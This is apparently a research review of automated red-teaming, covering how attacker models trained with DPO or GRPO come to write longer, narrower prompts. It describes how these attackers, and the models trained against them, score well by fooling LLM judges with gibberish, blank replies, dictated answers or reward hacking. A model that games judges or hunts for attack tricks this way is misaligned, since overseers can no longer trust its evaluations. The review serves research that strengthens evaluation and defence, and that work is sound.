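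In ASTPrompter, Hardy and colleagues score prompts by average log probability per token, which gives the attacker some protection against a bias towards short prompts. Total log probability would strongly favour short prompts, because a 40-token prompt averaging −3 per token would score −120, while a 10-token prompt with the same average would score −30. But their IPO loss still sums log-ratios across tokens, so a long preferred prompt can reach the target margin with a smaller change per token.

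In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues apply no length normalisation. The instructions they print tell the judge to ignore the length of the defender's responses, but this doesn't apply to the attacker's prompts. They also print two prompts from the trained attacker. One is about 150 words long, makes its request twice and twice says that help would be "greatly appreciated". The other is less than half as long. The first looks padded, but two examples can't show whether training lengthened the attacker's prompts.

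The clearest measurements of attack length come from an attacker trained with GRPO. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a study mainly about variety, recorded the average length of attacks before training, when it was 221 characters, and after 24 updates. The last column gives the share of attacks that worked on the original defender after training.

| Training run | Average length | Successful attacks |
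|---|---|---|
| Defender also trained | 311 characters | 84% |
| Attacker learning rate halved, defender also trained | 367 characters | 53% |
| Defender fixed | 418 characters | 67% |

Attacks became 41 to 89 per cent longer. The reward depended only on whether the attack succeeded, and GRPO's loss contains no margin between a winner and a loser, so the DPO mechanism can't explain the growth. Longer attacks may have worked better, or length may have been correlated with some other feature of successful attacks. The run with the shortest attacks had the highest success rate, so attacks didn't need to be very long to succeed. Tava ran each setting only once, so the differences between runs are uncertain.

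There is therefore little direct evidence about attackers trained with DPO. Attackers can write longer prompts as they improve, and DPO is known to be sensitive to length, but these studies don't measure how much DPO itself lengthens an attacker's prompts.

### A length-matched test

An experiment with four attackers could supply the missing evidence. All four would start from the same model and train on the same number of pairs, drawn from one pool of prompts labelled against the same target. Two would train on the pairs as collected, and the other two on a balanced set in which the longer prompt is the preferred one in half the pairs at every difference in length.

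| Pairs | Loss | What growth in prompt length would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | DPO | Labels, loss or both |
| As collected | SamPO | Mainly the labels |
| Balanced | DPO | Mainly the loss |
| Balanced | SamPO | Some other cause |

If only the first attacker's prompts grew longer, the loss would probably be amplifying an imbalance in the labels, as in the 60 per cent example. Each attacker would need several training runs, because the result of a single run could be due to chance.

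The developer would then have each trained attacker and the starting model write many prompts for the same held-out seeds, and record each prompt's length and whether it worked on one attempt. The developer would pair each trained attacker's prompts with starting-model prompts of nearly equal length for the same seeds, and compare the attacker's success rate with the starting model's across these pairs.

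Matching prompts by length matters because a change in length alone can raise the overall success rate. Suppose short prompts succeed 10 per cent of the time and long ones 30 per cent, both before and after training. If the attacker goes from writing long prompts 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent, its success rate rises from 14 to 26 per cent. A matched comparison would show no improvement, because its prompts are no better at either length.

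The starting model may write too few long prompts to match. Tava had a similar problem when comparing the variety of attacks within bands of similar length, because most comparisons fell in the longest band. Sampling more prompts from the starting model would help, and the developer should report how many prompts had no match.

The developer could also test whether length itself helps by adding neutral sentences about the history of bullfighting to short questions about red capes, without changing what the questions ask. If the target repeated the false belief more often in response to the padded questions, length would be part of what makes an attack work. If it didn't, long prompts would more likely succeed because of what their extra words say.

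## Why do trained attackers settle on one kind of prompt?

An attacker trained only to succeed tends to narrow until most of its prompts are versions of one idea, which is called mode collapse. A collapsed attacker can have a high attack success rate and still be a poor tool. If it always asks about the cues that matadors use, it may get the target to repeat the false belief that red angers bulls every time, but never test whether the target also repeats it when writing a children's story or answering a quiz.

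A narrow attacker also gives a defender little to learn from. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a GRPO-based system called AdvGRPO to train an attacker and a defender together. Their best defender's failure rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent. On DAN, whose prompts were less like the attacker's, it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent. They suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result on DAN, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

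### Even the exact optimum concentrates

Mode collapse can happen even when training works as intended. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two questions, which score 1.0 and 0.8. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better question at the optimum are e^(0.2/0.1) = e^2, or 7.4 to 1. If the developer makes the newly trained model the reference after each round, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 every time.

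| Rounds | Better question | Other question | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Entropy is the average of −log p over the attacker's outputs, where p is the probability of each output. It is highest when all outputs are equally likely and zero when the attacker always writes the same thing.

The KL penalty favours entropy to some extent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the KL divergence into the trained model's entropy plus the average log probability of its outputs under the reference model. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model can write keeps a nonzero probability. This prevention is very weak. After three rounds, the weaker question still has a nonzero probability, but a developer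 who samples 100 prompts has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing it.

Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's, leaves weaker prompts with more probability. In the example, the better question would get 81 per cent after one round instead of 88. At β = 0.01, the weaker question would keep 2.4 per cent, compared with about two in a billion under the usual penalty. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, cite earlier experiments in which this version of DPO gave the most varied outputs but lower accuracy. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that nearly all the probability still goes to one strategy when the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

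*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes are rewarded more. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward, which would give the two questions probabilities of 56 and 44 per cent.

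Training can leave an attacker's prompts less varied than the optimal policy's. A network can easily memorise one prompt that works but has trouble matching an exact distribution over many, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β makes memorising worthwhile. Suppose one attacker always writes the same successful prompt, which the reference model writes once in 1,000 times. Its KL divergence is log 1,000 = 6.9. A varied attacker succeeds 95 per cent of the time with a divergence of 1. At β = 0.1, reward minus β times the divergence is 0.31 for the memoriser and 0.85 for the varied attacker. At β = 0.005, the memoriser scores higher, at 0.965 against 0.945.

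An attacker can come to favour one prompt over another even when both earn the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified form of GRPO with no KL penalty, in which training raises the score of a successful output faster the more often the model already writes it. If two questions always work and the attacker starts by writing one 20 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the score of the more common question rises twice as fast. In the limit, the attacker writes only that question.

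### An attacker that learned to ask for repetition

The clearest case under DPO comes from Li and colleagues, who call their attackers investigator agents. One task was to make the target, a Llama 3.1 model without chat training, produce a given piece of ordinary web text. They took 64-token passages from web pages, let the target continue each one, and gave the attacker only the continuation as its seed. The attacker had to write a passage that would lead to it. Every seed therefore had at least one good answer, the original passage.

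The attacker was first trained by imitation on a million such pairs. DPO on 25,000 more seeds then trained it to copy the desired text into its prompt. When the desired text described the red panda, the prompt contained most of its sentences, almost word for word. In some runs, the attacker mainly wrote requests to repeat the text.

The attacker improved on the score used in training, as the target's average log probability for the desired text rose from −1.229 to −0.922. Meanwhile, the entropy of the attacker's prompts fell from 0.897 to 0.400. But prompts that ask the target to repeat a sentence are of little use in testing. If a target writes that red angers bulls when asked to repeat that sentence, it has followed an instruction, and the developer still doesn't know whether it would mislead someone who asked a real question.

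### Frank-Wolfe training

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train several attackers in turn, each with a penalty for writing what the earlier ones would write. It adapts an optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. With x as the desired text and y as the attacker's prompt, it works as follows:

1. Train an attacker with DPO, starting from the imitation model and scoring each prompt by log p_target(x|y).
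2. Change the score of a prompt to log p_target(x|y) − λ · log p_mix(y|x), where p_mix is the mixture of all attackers so far. A prompt that they would probably have written now scores lower than an equally effective one that they would not.
3. Go back to the imitation model and train a new attacker with DPO, using the new score to pick winners.
4. Add the new attacker to the mixture, with equal weight for every attacker, and return to step 2.

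The mixture is a set of separate networks. To use it, a developer picks one at random for each prompt.

The penalty comes from an objective that rewards entropy separately:

average of log p_target(x|y) + β₁ · H(p) − β₂ · H(p, p_target)

H(p) is the attacker's entropy. The cross-entropy H(p, p_target) is the average of −log p_target(y), which is low when prompts are fluent. The KL divergence between attacker and target equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the last two terms therefore combine into an ordinary KL penalty, and the objective is roughly the one behind DPO. (The match is only rough because DPO measures departure from the attacker's own reference model, not from the target.) To give variety more weight than fluency, β₁ must be larger. Regrouping the terms gives

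average of log p_target(x|y) + λ · H(p) − β₂ · KL(p ‖ p_target), with λ = β₁ − β₂

DPO needs a score for each prompt, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution. The Frank-Wolfe method gets round this by replacing the entropy with its linear approximation at the current mixture. The derivative of H(p) with respect to the probability of prompt y is −log p(y|x) − 1. The −1 is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect which one wins. What remains is −λ · log p_mix(y|x), the penalty in step 2. (The printed algorithm passes λ to DPO as its β, but the derivation requires β₂.)

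For the two questions about the bull, with λ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.1, exact optimisation at each round would give these shares for the better question:

| Round | New attacker | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 3 | 96% | 61% |

The optimum of the full objective is 58 per cent, so the mixture gets close to it within three rounds. Each new attacker is still very narrow, and the variety comes from combining them.

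Later attackers found other approaches on the web texts. For the red panda, one wrote a list of facts that broke off just before the desired text, and another wrote the opening of a news report. The last two score columns below show the average score and the best score among several prompts for each seed.

| Attacker | Entropy | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.897 | −1.229 | −0.844 |
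| Round 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.400 | −0.922 | −0.621 |
| Round 2 | 2.578 | −1.406 | −1.067 |
| Round 3 | 1.662 | −1.255 | −0.885 |
| Round 4 | 1.088 | −1.015 | −0.599 |
| Mixture of all four | 1.432 | −1.150 | −0.528 |

The mixture's prompts were worse on average than ordinary DPO's, but its best prompt was better. This tradeoff suits a developer who can try several prompts per seed and keep the most effective one. The benefit depends on the task. On misconceptions, the mixture's success rate was only 1.5 percentage points above DPO's.

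High entropy alone has little value. The round 2 attacker had the highest entropy but did worse than imitation on both scores. The round 4 attacker beat ordinary DPO on best score and had nearly three times its entropy, so a developer who wants a single model could use it instead of the mixture.

The mixture's entropy of 1.432 is exactly the average of its four members' entropies. This figure may understate the mixture's variety, because the choice among four attackers can add as much as log 4 = 1.39 to the entropy of a whole prompt. For harmful requests, the four attackers' reported entropies average 0.38, so a mixture of them could reach at most 1.77. The mixture's reported entropy is 2.08, so these figures can't all describe the same attackers on the same scale.

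An attacker that has collapsed is a poor basis for the penalty on the next attacker. In the tests on harmful text, Li and colleagues found that the best attacker from a round sometimes had too little entropy to guide the next one. They instead based the penalty on the attacker from that round's second iteration of DPO, because it had a similar strategy but more varied wording. A collapsed attacker probably works poorly because it gives a high probability only to its most common wording, so the next attacker can avoid the penalty by changing a few words and keeping the same idea.

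### Is DPO to blame?

DPO can make attackers more likely to settle on one kind of prompt, because its loss treats even a small lead as unlimited when a fixed score picks the winners. But attackers trained by reinforcement learning narrow too. An early example was Perez and colleagues' attacker, which kept asking about being invisible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that most of AdvGRPO's attacks ended up with the same kind of fictional framing.

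Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this narrowing with a different defender and measured it. The attacker trained with GRPO and was rewarded only for success, while the defender trained with DPO. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 held-out seeds. A separate network turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and Tava calculated

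retention = (average distance between the trained attacker's prompts for the same seed) / (the same average before training)

After 24 attacker updates, the three runs gave these results. Success is on the first attempt against the original defender.

| Run | Retention | Retention at similar lengths | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 0% | 58% |
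| 3 | 63% | 72% | 0% | 77% |

In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value before falling, so a check early in training would have missed the problem. Across the runs, one framing grew from 14 per cent of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63 per cent in the last three. But in run 3, variety fell just as much even though no framing had more than 32 per cent at the end, so the attacks must have become more alike within each framing.

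Tava stopped training after seeing that retention had fallen below the chosen threshold of 75 per cent, and stopping at that point may exaggerate the result somewhat. The result is still fairly convincing because the fall was large and the runs agreed.

In the follow-up study, which also supplied the attack lengths in the previous section, Tava looked for the cause. The attacker retained 52 per cent of its variety against a fixed defender and 55 per cent against one that was also training. This suggests that the loss did not come from the defender learning to resist most attacks and leaving only a few that worked. With its learning rate halved, the attacker retained 71 per cent, mostly because it had learned less. When 40 to 50 per cent of attacks succeeded, the slower attacker had retained 75 per cent and the faster one 93 per cent.

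The reward for success is a more likely cause. In all 72 updates of the three original runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. An attack whose nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Training on success would therefore narrow the attacker's range of prompts at every step. Tava did not test a different reward, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

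None of these studies compares the variety of matched attackers trained with DPO and GRPO, but an experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues on a harmless task shows what DPO adds to imitation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job in a fixed format. Over 10,000 attempts, they divided the number of different values for each detail by the number of valid outputs, then averaged the three ratios.

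| Training | Different values per valid output | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Imitation, offline | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Imitation, online | 17.1% | 99.5% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |

The drop in the share of different values under offline DPO, from 24.1 to 20.4 per cent, is misleading, because repeats become more common in a larger sample and the untrained model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs. The untrained model gave about 1,100 different values of each kind, and the offline DPO model gave about 2,000. Variety did collapse under online DPO, where nearly 10,000 valid outputs contained only about 850 different values.

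DPO kept more variety than imitation when trained offline, but much less when trained online. In online training, as the model's outputs become more alike, so do the pairs it trains on. This is a problem for attackers because fresh pairs are also the best way to correct prompts that an offline dataset never covers.

### Rewarding new wording or new strategies

The simplest remedy is to reward randomness in the attacker's choice of tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens of each attack. The average distance between attacks for the same seed rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, while the success rate fell from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. Rebalancing the updates to keep token entropy stable left both the success rate and the distance almost unchanged.

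Token entropy can be high even when every prompt uses the same idea. If an attacker asks for a story about a matador and chooses among four equally likely synonyms at each of five places, it can write 4^5 = 1,024 different prompts. Their entropy is ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats, but a developer who has read one learns almost nothing new from the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful reward must compare strategies or meanings instead of tokens.

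In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reward with GRPO on multi-turn attacks. For the strategy reward, another model labels the strategies in each attack, and attacks with uncommon labels get more. The main part of this reward is −log of a strategy's share in the group. If seven of eight attacks use one strategy and the eighth uses another, the seven get 0.13 each and the eighth gets 2.08. The content reward is higher when an attack's embedding is far from those of other attacks, after a calculation removes the seed's subject. An attack gets either reward only if it is effective enough.

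Removing one part at a time, on 30 seeds with five attacks each, gave these results:

| Training | Success on one attempt | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No content reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| No effectiveness requirement | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The content reward seems to matter more for variety, but the measure is biased towards it because both use distances between embeddings. A count of distinct strategies might give the opposite ranking. The first three rows differ by at most 14 successful attacks out of 150, which could be due to chance. The effectiveness requirement clearly matters, because without it the attacker produced more varied attacks that often failed.

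Song and colleagues also show that embeddings reflect strategy only weakly. Two prompts with the same seed and strategy had an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.72 (where 1 means the same direction), depending on the embedding model and the list of strategies. Changing only the strategy lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.65, and changing only the seed lowered it to between 0.35 and 0.40. By these figures, an attacker that went from always varying its strategy to never varying it would still keep 71 to 81 per cent of the average distance between its prompts. Tava's attackers kept 61 to 63 per cent, which suggests that the content of their prompts also became more alike, although Tava used a different embedding model.

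The easiest way to make DPO favour variety is to change how the pairs are chosen. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), does this without changing the loss. It samples many outputs for the same input and separates a high-scoring group from a low-scoring one. The winner is the rarest output in the high-scoring group, and the loser is the most common output in the low-scoring group. Rarity can be measured by an output's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by using another language model as a judge.

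On the persona task, online DivPO raised the share of different values to 54.1 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for online DPO, with almost no loss of valid outputs. On a task that asked for five words for a story with a given title, one version of DivPO produced 75 per cent more variety than DPO, but its quality score was 6 per cent lower.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not test DivPO on attackers, but its rule is easy to adapt. Suppose seven questions about the bull succeed, six about matadors' cues and one about why a rodeo clown wears a red shirt. Ordinary selection by score would probably pick one of the six as the winner, while DivPO would pick the rodeo question because it is rarer. If rarity is measured by the model's probabilities, though, an oddly worded matador question could win instead, so a judge that compares strategies would suit attackers better.

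Choosing rare successes also makes the labels more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts a failed prompt as a success, DivPO is especially likely to pick it as the winner when it is unlike the prompts that usually work. This makes it more important to require several flagged responses before a prompt can win.

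## How do attackers score well without finding a real failure?

An attack success rate counts the responses that a judge marked as failures, but some of those responses reveal no fault that a developer would want to fix. The attacker may have changed the question, got a meaningless reply or told the target what to write. These false successes do more harm in DPO training than in a one-off test, because each one can become the preferred prompt in a training pair.

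### Four kinds of empty success

Suppose the seed asks why matadors wave red capes, and the attacker's task is to get the target to say, as a fact, that red angers bulls. Here are four invented examples of prompts that could win without finding a fault:

| Problem | Prompt | Target's reply | Why the prompt can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt abandons the seed's meaning | A request for a fable about a bull that hates red | A fable in which red enrages a bull | The reply contains the false belief |
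| The target produces gibberish | A long, garbled question about capes | "Red cape the bull bull angry red" | The reply is not a correct answer |
| The judge misreads an empty reply | A question that the target leaves unanswered | A single colon | The judge marks it as a failure by mistake |
| The prompt dictates the answer | An order to repeat "Red makes bulls angry" | "Red makes bulls angry" | The reply matches the desired words |

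Li and colleagues report a case much like the fable. The seed question was whether a person can turn into a vampire, and the wrong answer was that a vampire's bite will do it. The attacker wrote in the first person as someone who had been bitten and could feel their blood changing. The target replied that vampire saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA. This reply supports the wrong answer, but the prompt reads like the opening of a story, and a story can include vampires without misleading anyone, so a sincere question would have been a better test.

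When a prompt dictates the answer, the judge may be accurate and the fault lies in how the developer defined success. Li and colleagues give the example of getting a target to write "over the lazy dog". The prompts "The quick brown fox jumps" and "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" both make those words very probable, so a score based on probability does little to favour the first, even though the second dictates the answer.

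Dictation can also be less obvious. One of the DPO attacker's prompts, meant to make the target show signs of a mental disorder, contained a first-person passage about being unable to throw away old receipts, with an instruction to rewrite it from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things. The printed examples from two later attackers also include instructions to rewrite a passage. A target that complies has completed a writing exercise, so the success rate of about 80 per cent on this task may partly measure how well the target follows instructions.

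Judges can give the wrong verdict even on a reply with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35 per cent of the time. On a set of mathematics problems, a specialised judge accepted a single blank space as a correct answer 66.8 per cent of the time.

A reply can also begin as if the attack had succeeded and then contain nothing useful. Li and colleagues used a judge to check replies to harmful requests. Its instructions include an example in which the target agrees to a dangerous request and then describes baking a cake, which the judge should score 2 out of 10.

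### How a trick takes over the pairs

Suppose 99 per cent of the attacker's prompts are ordinary questions, and the target really fails on 20 per cent of them. The other 1 per cent all use one trick, such as asking for a fable. The trick never reveals a real failure, but the judge counts it as a success 90 per cent of the time.

If the attacker writes five prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, the trick will appear about 250 times, so it will be in the pairs from the start. When a trick and an ordinary question form a pair, the odds that the trick is the winner are

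(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.1) = 36 to 1

At β = 1, a round of DPO that reaches its optimum multiplies the trick's odds by the same factor. If the latest attacker becomes the reference model each time, the results are:

| Rounds | Prompts that use the trick | Success rate according to the judge | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 39% | 15% |
| 2 | 93% | 85% | 1.4% |
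| 3 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.04% |

This is over-optimisation in its strict sense. At β = 0.1, a single round would be enough to make nearly every prompt a trick.

Which tricks the attacker learns depends on how developers choose the winning prompts. If they rank prompts by how likely the target model is to produce a stored sentence, an order to repeat that sentence will beat almost any real question. A prompt that draws a blank reply gains nothing under that rule, but it can win when a judge reads the replies and mistakes the blank one for a failure. Gibberish is most likely to win when the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's.

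### How AdvGame's judge is designed

Paulus and colleagues train an attacker and a defender together in AdvGame. They use the judge's rules to exclude some attacks that would score well without exposing a real failure from the preference pairs. One language model does all the judging, with different instructions for each task.

A prompt can't win unless it passes the faithfulness check, which tests whether it keeps the seed's meaning. The attacker's instructions explain what it must preserve. When the seed is harmful, a response to the rewritten prompt must also answer the seed, so the attacker can't swap the request for an easier one. When the seed is benign, a response to the seed must also answer the rewritten prompt. This stops the attacker from adding a dangerous request to a question about red capes and winning when the defender rightly refuses it.

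If both prompts pass, the judge compares the defender's responses against the original seed. The attacker wins with the response that complies more fully if the seed is harmful, or deflects more if the seed is benign.

If the attacker's reward were simply the defender's reward reversed, an attacker could score well by getting the defender to write something unreadable. The defender's scoring guide gives an unreadable response 0 to 2 points out of 10, the same range it gives a response that directly does what a harmful request asks.

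| Response to a harmful request | Defender's score | Attacker's reward if reversed | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the request asks | 0–2 | High | High |
| Offers safe, related information | 8–10 | Low | Low |
| Gibberish | 0–2 | High | Low |

Making a model produce gibberish is probably easier than getting it to comply, so an attacker trained on the reversed reward would tend to learn to do that instead. The argument is convincing, but Paulus and colleagues report no experiment that changes only this reward.

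If both responses are gibberish, the judge still picks one, and the prompt that produced it becomes a winner. The faithfulness check covers only the prompts, so it can't correct the judge's errors about the responses. Because one model does all the judging, a mistake it tends to make may affect every stage.

### Judging responses together or separately

Paulus and colleagues replaced the pairwise judge with a scalar one that scored each response alone, and the response with the higher score won. Under their published instructions, the pairwise judge also gives each response a score from 0 to 10, so the main difference was whether the judge could compare the two directly.

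Separate scoring produced a worse defender, even though both the attacker and the defender earned higher rewards during training. The defender's failure rate on HarmBench was 14.1 per cent instead of 4.7, and its score for general usefulness on Arena-Hard was 56.3 instead of 61.3.

The curves were misleading because each run's rewards came from its own judge, and a more lenient judge would give the same responses higher rewards. Similarly, rewards rose when Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which they take as a possible sign that the models were exploiting the smaller judge.

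The experiment is good evidence that separate scoring trained a worse defender in this system, and that the training reward was a poor measure of quality. It doesn't prove reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, because separate scoring may just have produced noisier labels. Two slightly different responses may both get an 8 when scored alone, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary. A judge that saw them together could have picked the better one. Arbitrary labels would weaken training even if neither model had learned to exploit the judge.

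Separate scoring also changed both the attacker's pairs and the defender's pairs, so the result doesn't show which model was responsible. Researchers could test for reward hacking by saving responses from several points in training, scoring all of them with both judges, and asking people to rate a sample. If the separate scores rose while the human ratings fell, that would be strong evidence of reward hacking. Paulus and colleagues don't claim that joint judging is always better, and they suggest a better reward model might close some of the gap.

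Other research suggests the opposite. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), features that the judge favoured but that were unrelated to quality reversed about 35 per cent of pairwise choices and only 9 per cent of judgements based on absolute scores. Earlier work summarised in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) may explain the conflict. It found that pairwise judges are more biased towards superficial qualities such as length and tone, while adversarial responses more easily fool judges that score one response at a time. The safer judging method may therefore depend on which weakness the trained model learns to exploit first.

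Pairwise judges also pick a winner when two responses barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale. It still picked winners, and on questions with almost equal scores, it often changed its choice when it repeated the comparison. An attacker's pairs are likely to include many such cases, especially when both prompts have failed. Developers could ask the judge again with the responses in the opposite order and drop the pair if the winner changes. This takes extra calls to the judge but no extra calls to the target.

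### How much judges misstate success

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges on the same 596 responses, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier built for HarmBench, and the other three were small chat models prompted to judge. By majority vote, the human labellers found about 45 per cent of the responses harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's other figures.

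| Judge | Flagged responses that were harmful | Harmful responses that it flagged | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many responses and the chat models missed many harmful ones. The same responses could therefore give an attacker a reported success rate of anywhere from 3 to 53 per cent, depending on which model judged them. Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, and larger models might do much better. The comparison also favours the classifier, because the responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate it.

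The same classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time in Gao's test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on responses to unmodified harmful requests was as low as 45 per cent for one target and 58 per cent for another. That sample was unusually hard, but the contrast still shows that a judge's accuracy on one set of responses is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. For the classifier, this gives 0.53 × 0.835 = 44 per cent, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how often the target fails. If the target failed only 5 per cent of the time and the classifier kept the same error rates, the classifier would flag 20 per cent of responses, and only about a quarter of those would be harmful. Multiplying that 20 per cent by the old precision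 would give 17 per cent, more than three times the true rate. The precision therefore has to come from labelled responses to the attack being tested, as Gao recommends.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a study of an attacker trained with DPO, found a larger gap. In the worst case, the success rate was 36.7 per cent according to the automated judge and 11.7 per cent according to human labels, so the judge overstated success by 213 per cent. The attacker in this case had not yet had any DPO training, so the error can't be a result of DPO teaching it to exploit the judge. Among the candidate judges compared in the study, one counted empty replies as successes, and others gave high harmfulness scores to garbled text.

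After a correction for the judge's false alarms, the trained attacker still did clearly better than the untrained one, which suggests that at least some of its gains were real. But the human evidence is limited. One author did all the labelling, though without knowing which attack had produced each response, and the 213 per cent figure is based on 65 responses.

### What a sound evaluation needs

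A second judge can reveal over-optimisation. It should be a different model from the one that chose the winners and have differently worded instructions, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Before training, a developer can test both judges on a blank reply, some random words, and a correct explanation that mentions the false belief about bulls. These tests will expose obvious weaknesses, but only those the developer has thought of.

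Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were almost unanimous on some kinds of request and still disagreed with people. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was right as little as 17 per cent of the time, far less often than if it had guessed. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem.

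The evaluation therefore also needs human labels. Labellers should see responses to the original and trained attackers in random order, without knowing which attacker prompted each response. The sample should include responses that the judge did not flag. Labelling only flagged responses takes less work, and both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and the study of the DPO-trained attacker did this, but it can't show how many real failures the judge missed.

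A small sample of flagged responses gives only a rough estimate of precision. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A trick that accounts for 2 per cent of flagged responses has a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample.

Human labellers make mistakes too. Gao had two people label 80 harmful responses that included harmless text intended to mislead judges. They agreed on 75, and in two of the five disagreements, the harmless text had misled one of them. Labellers also need a clear definition of failure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response counted as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if its information was wrong. Another developer might count only responses whose information would work, and would get a lower failure rate from the same responses.

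Human labels can help to correct a success rate based on several attempts. If the judge flagged K responses for a seed, and its precision is p, the chance that at least one is a real failure is

1 − (1 − p)^K

provided the judge's errors are independent. With a precision of 22 per cent and five flagged responses, this gives 71 per cent. But if all five responses come from the same trick, they may all be false alarms together, and the real chance could be close to zero. An attacker that has settled on one kind of prompt makes this more likely, so labellers should check several different strategies for each seed where they can.

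Held-out seeds test whether an attacker has learned more than how to handle its training goals. They must be kept separate from those goals from the start. Li and colleagues generated their training goals for harmful text by showing a language model three examples at a time from the test set, which probably made the test easier. Keeping whole topics out of training would make the test stricter. But held-out seeds are poor at detecting empty successes, because telling the target model to repeat a sentence works just as well when the attacker has never seen the sentence.

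Comparing the meaning of each successful prompt with that of its seed addresses this more directly, but it is hard to decide how strict to be. A strict check might reject the bullfighting question that Li and colleagues' attacker wrote, because it mentioned neither red nor anger, even though an ordinary person could easily ask it. A looser check might accept the fable. It helps to ask whether the reply would mislead someone who sincerely wrote the prompt.

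To find prompts that dictate the answer, a program can search each prompt for the words the attacker wants in the answer, but a person or another model should review the matches because some are fair tests. For example, "Since red angers bulls, what should I wear to cross a field?" contains the false belief, but a good model would correct it before giving advice.
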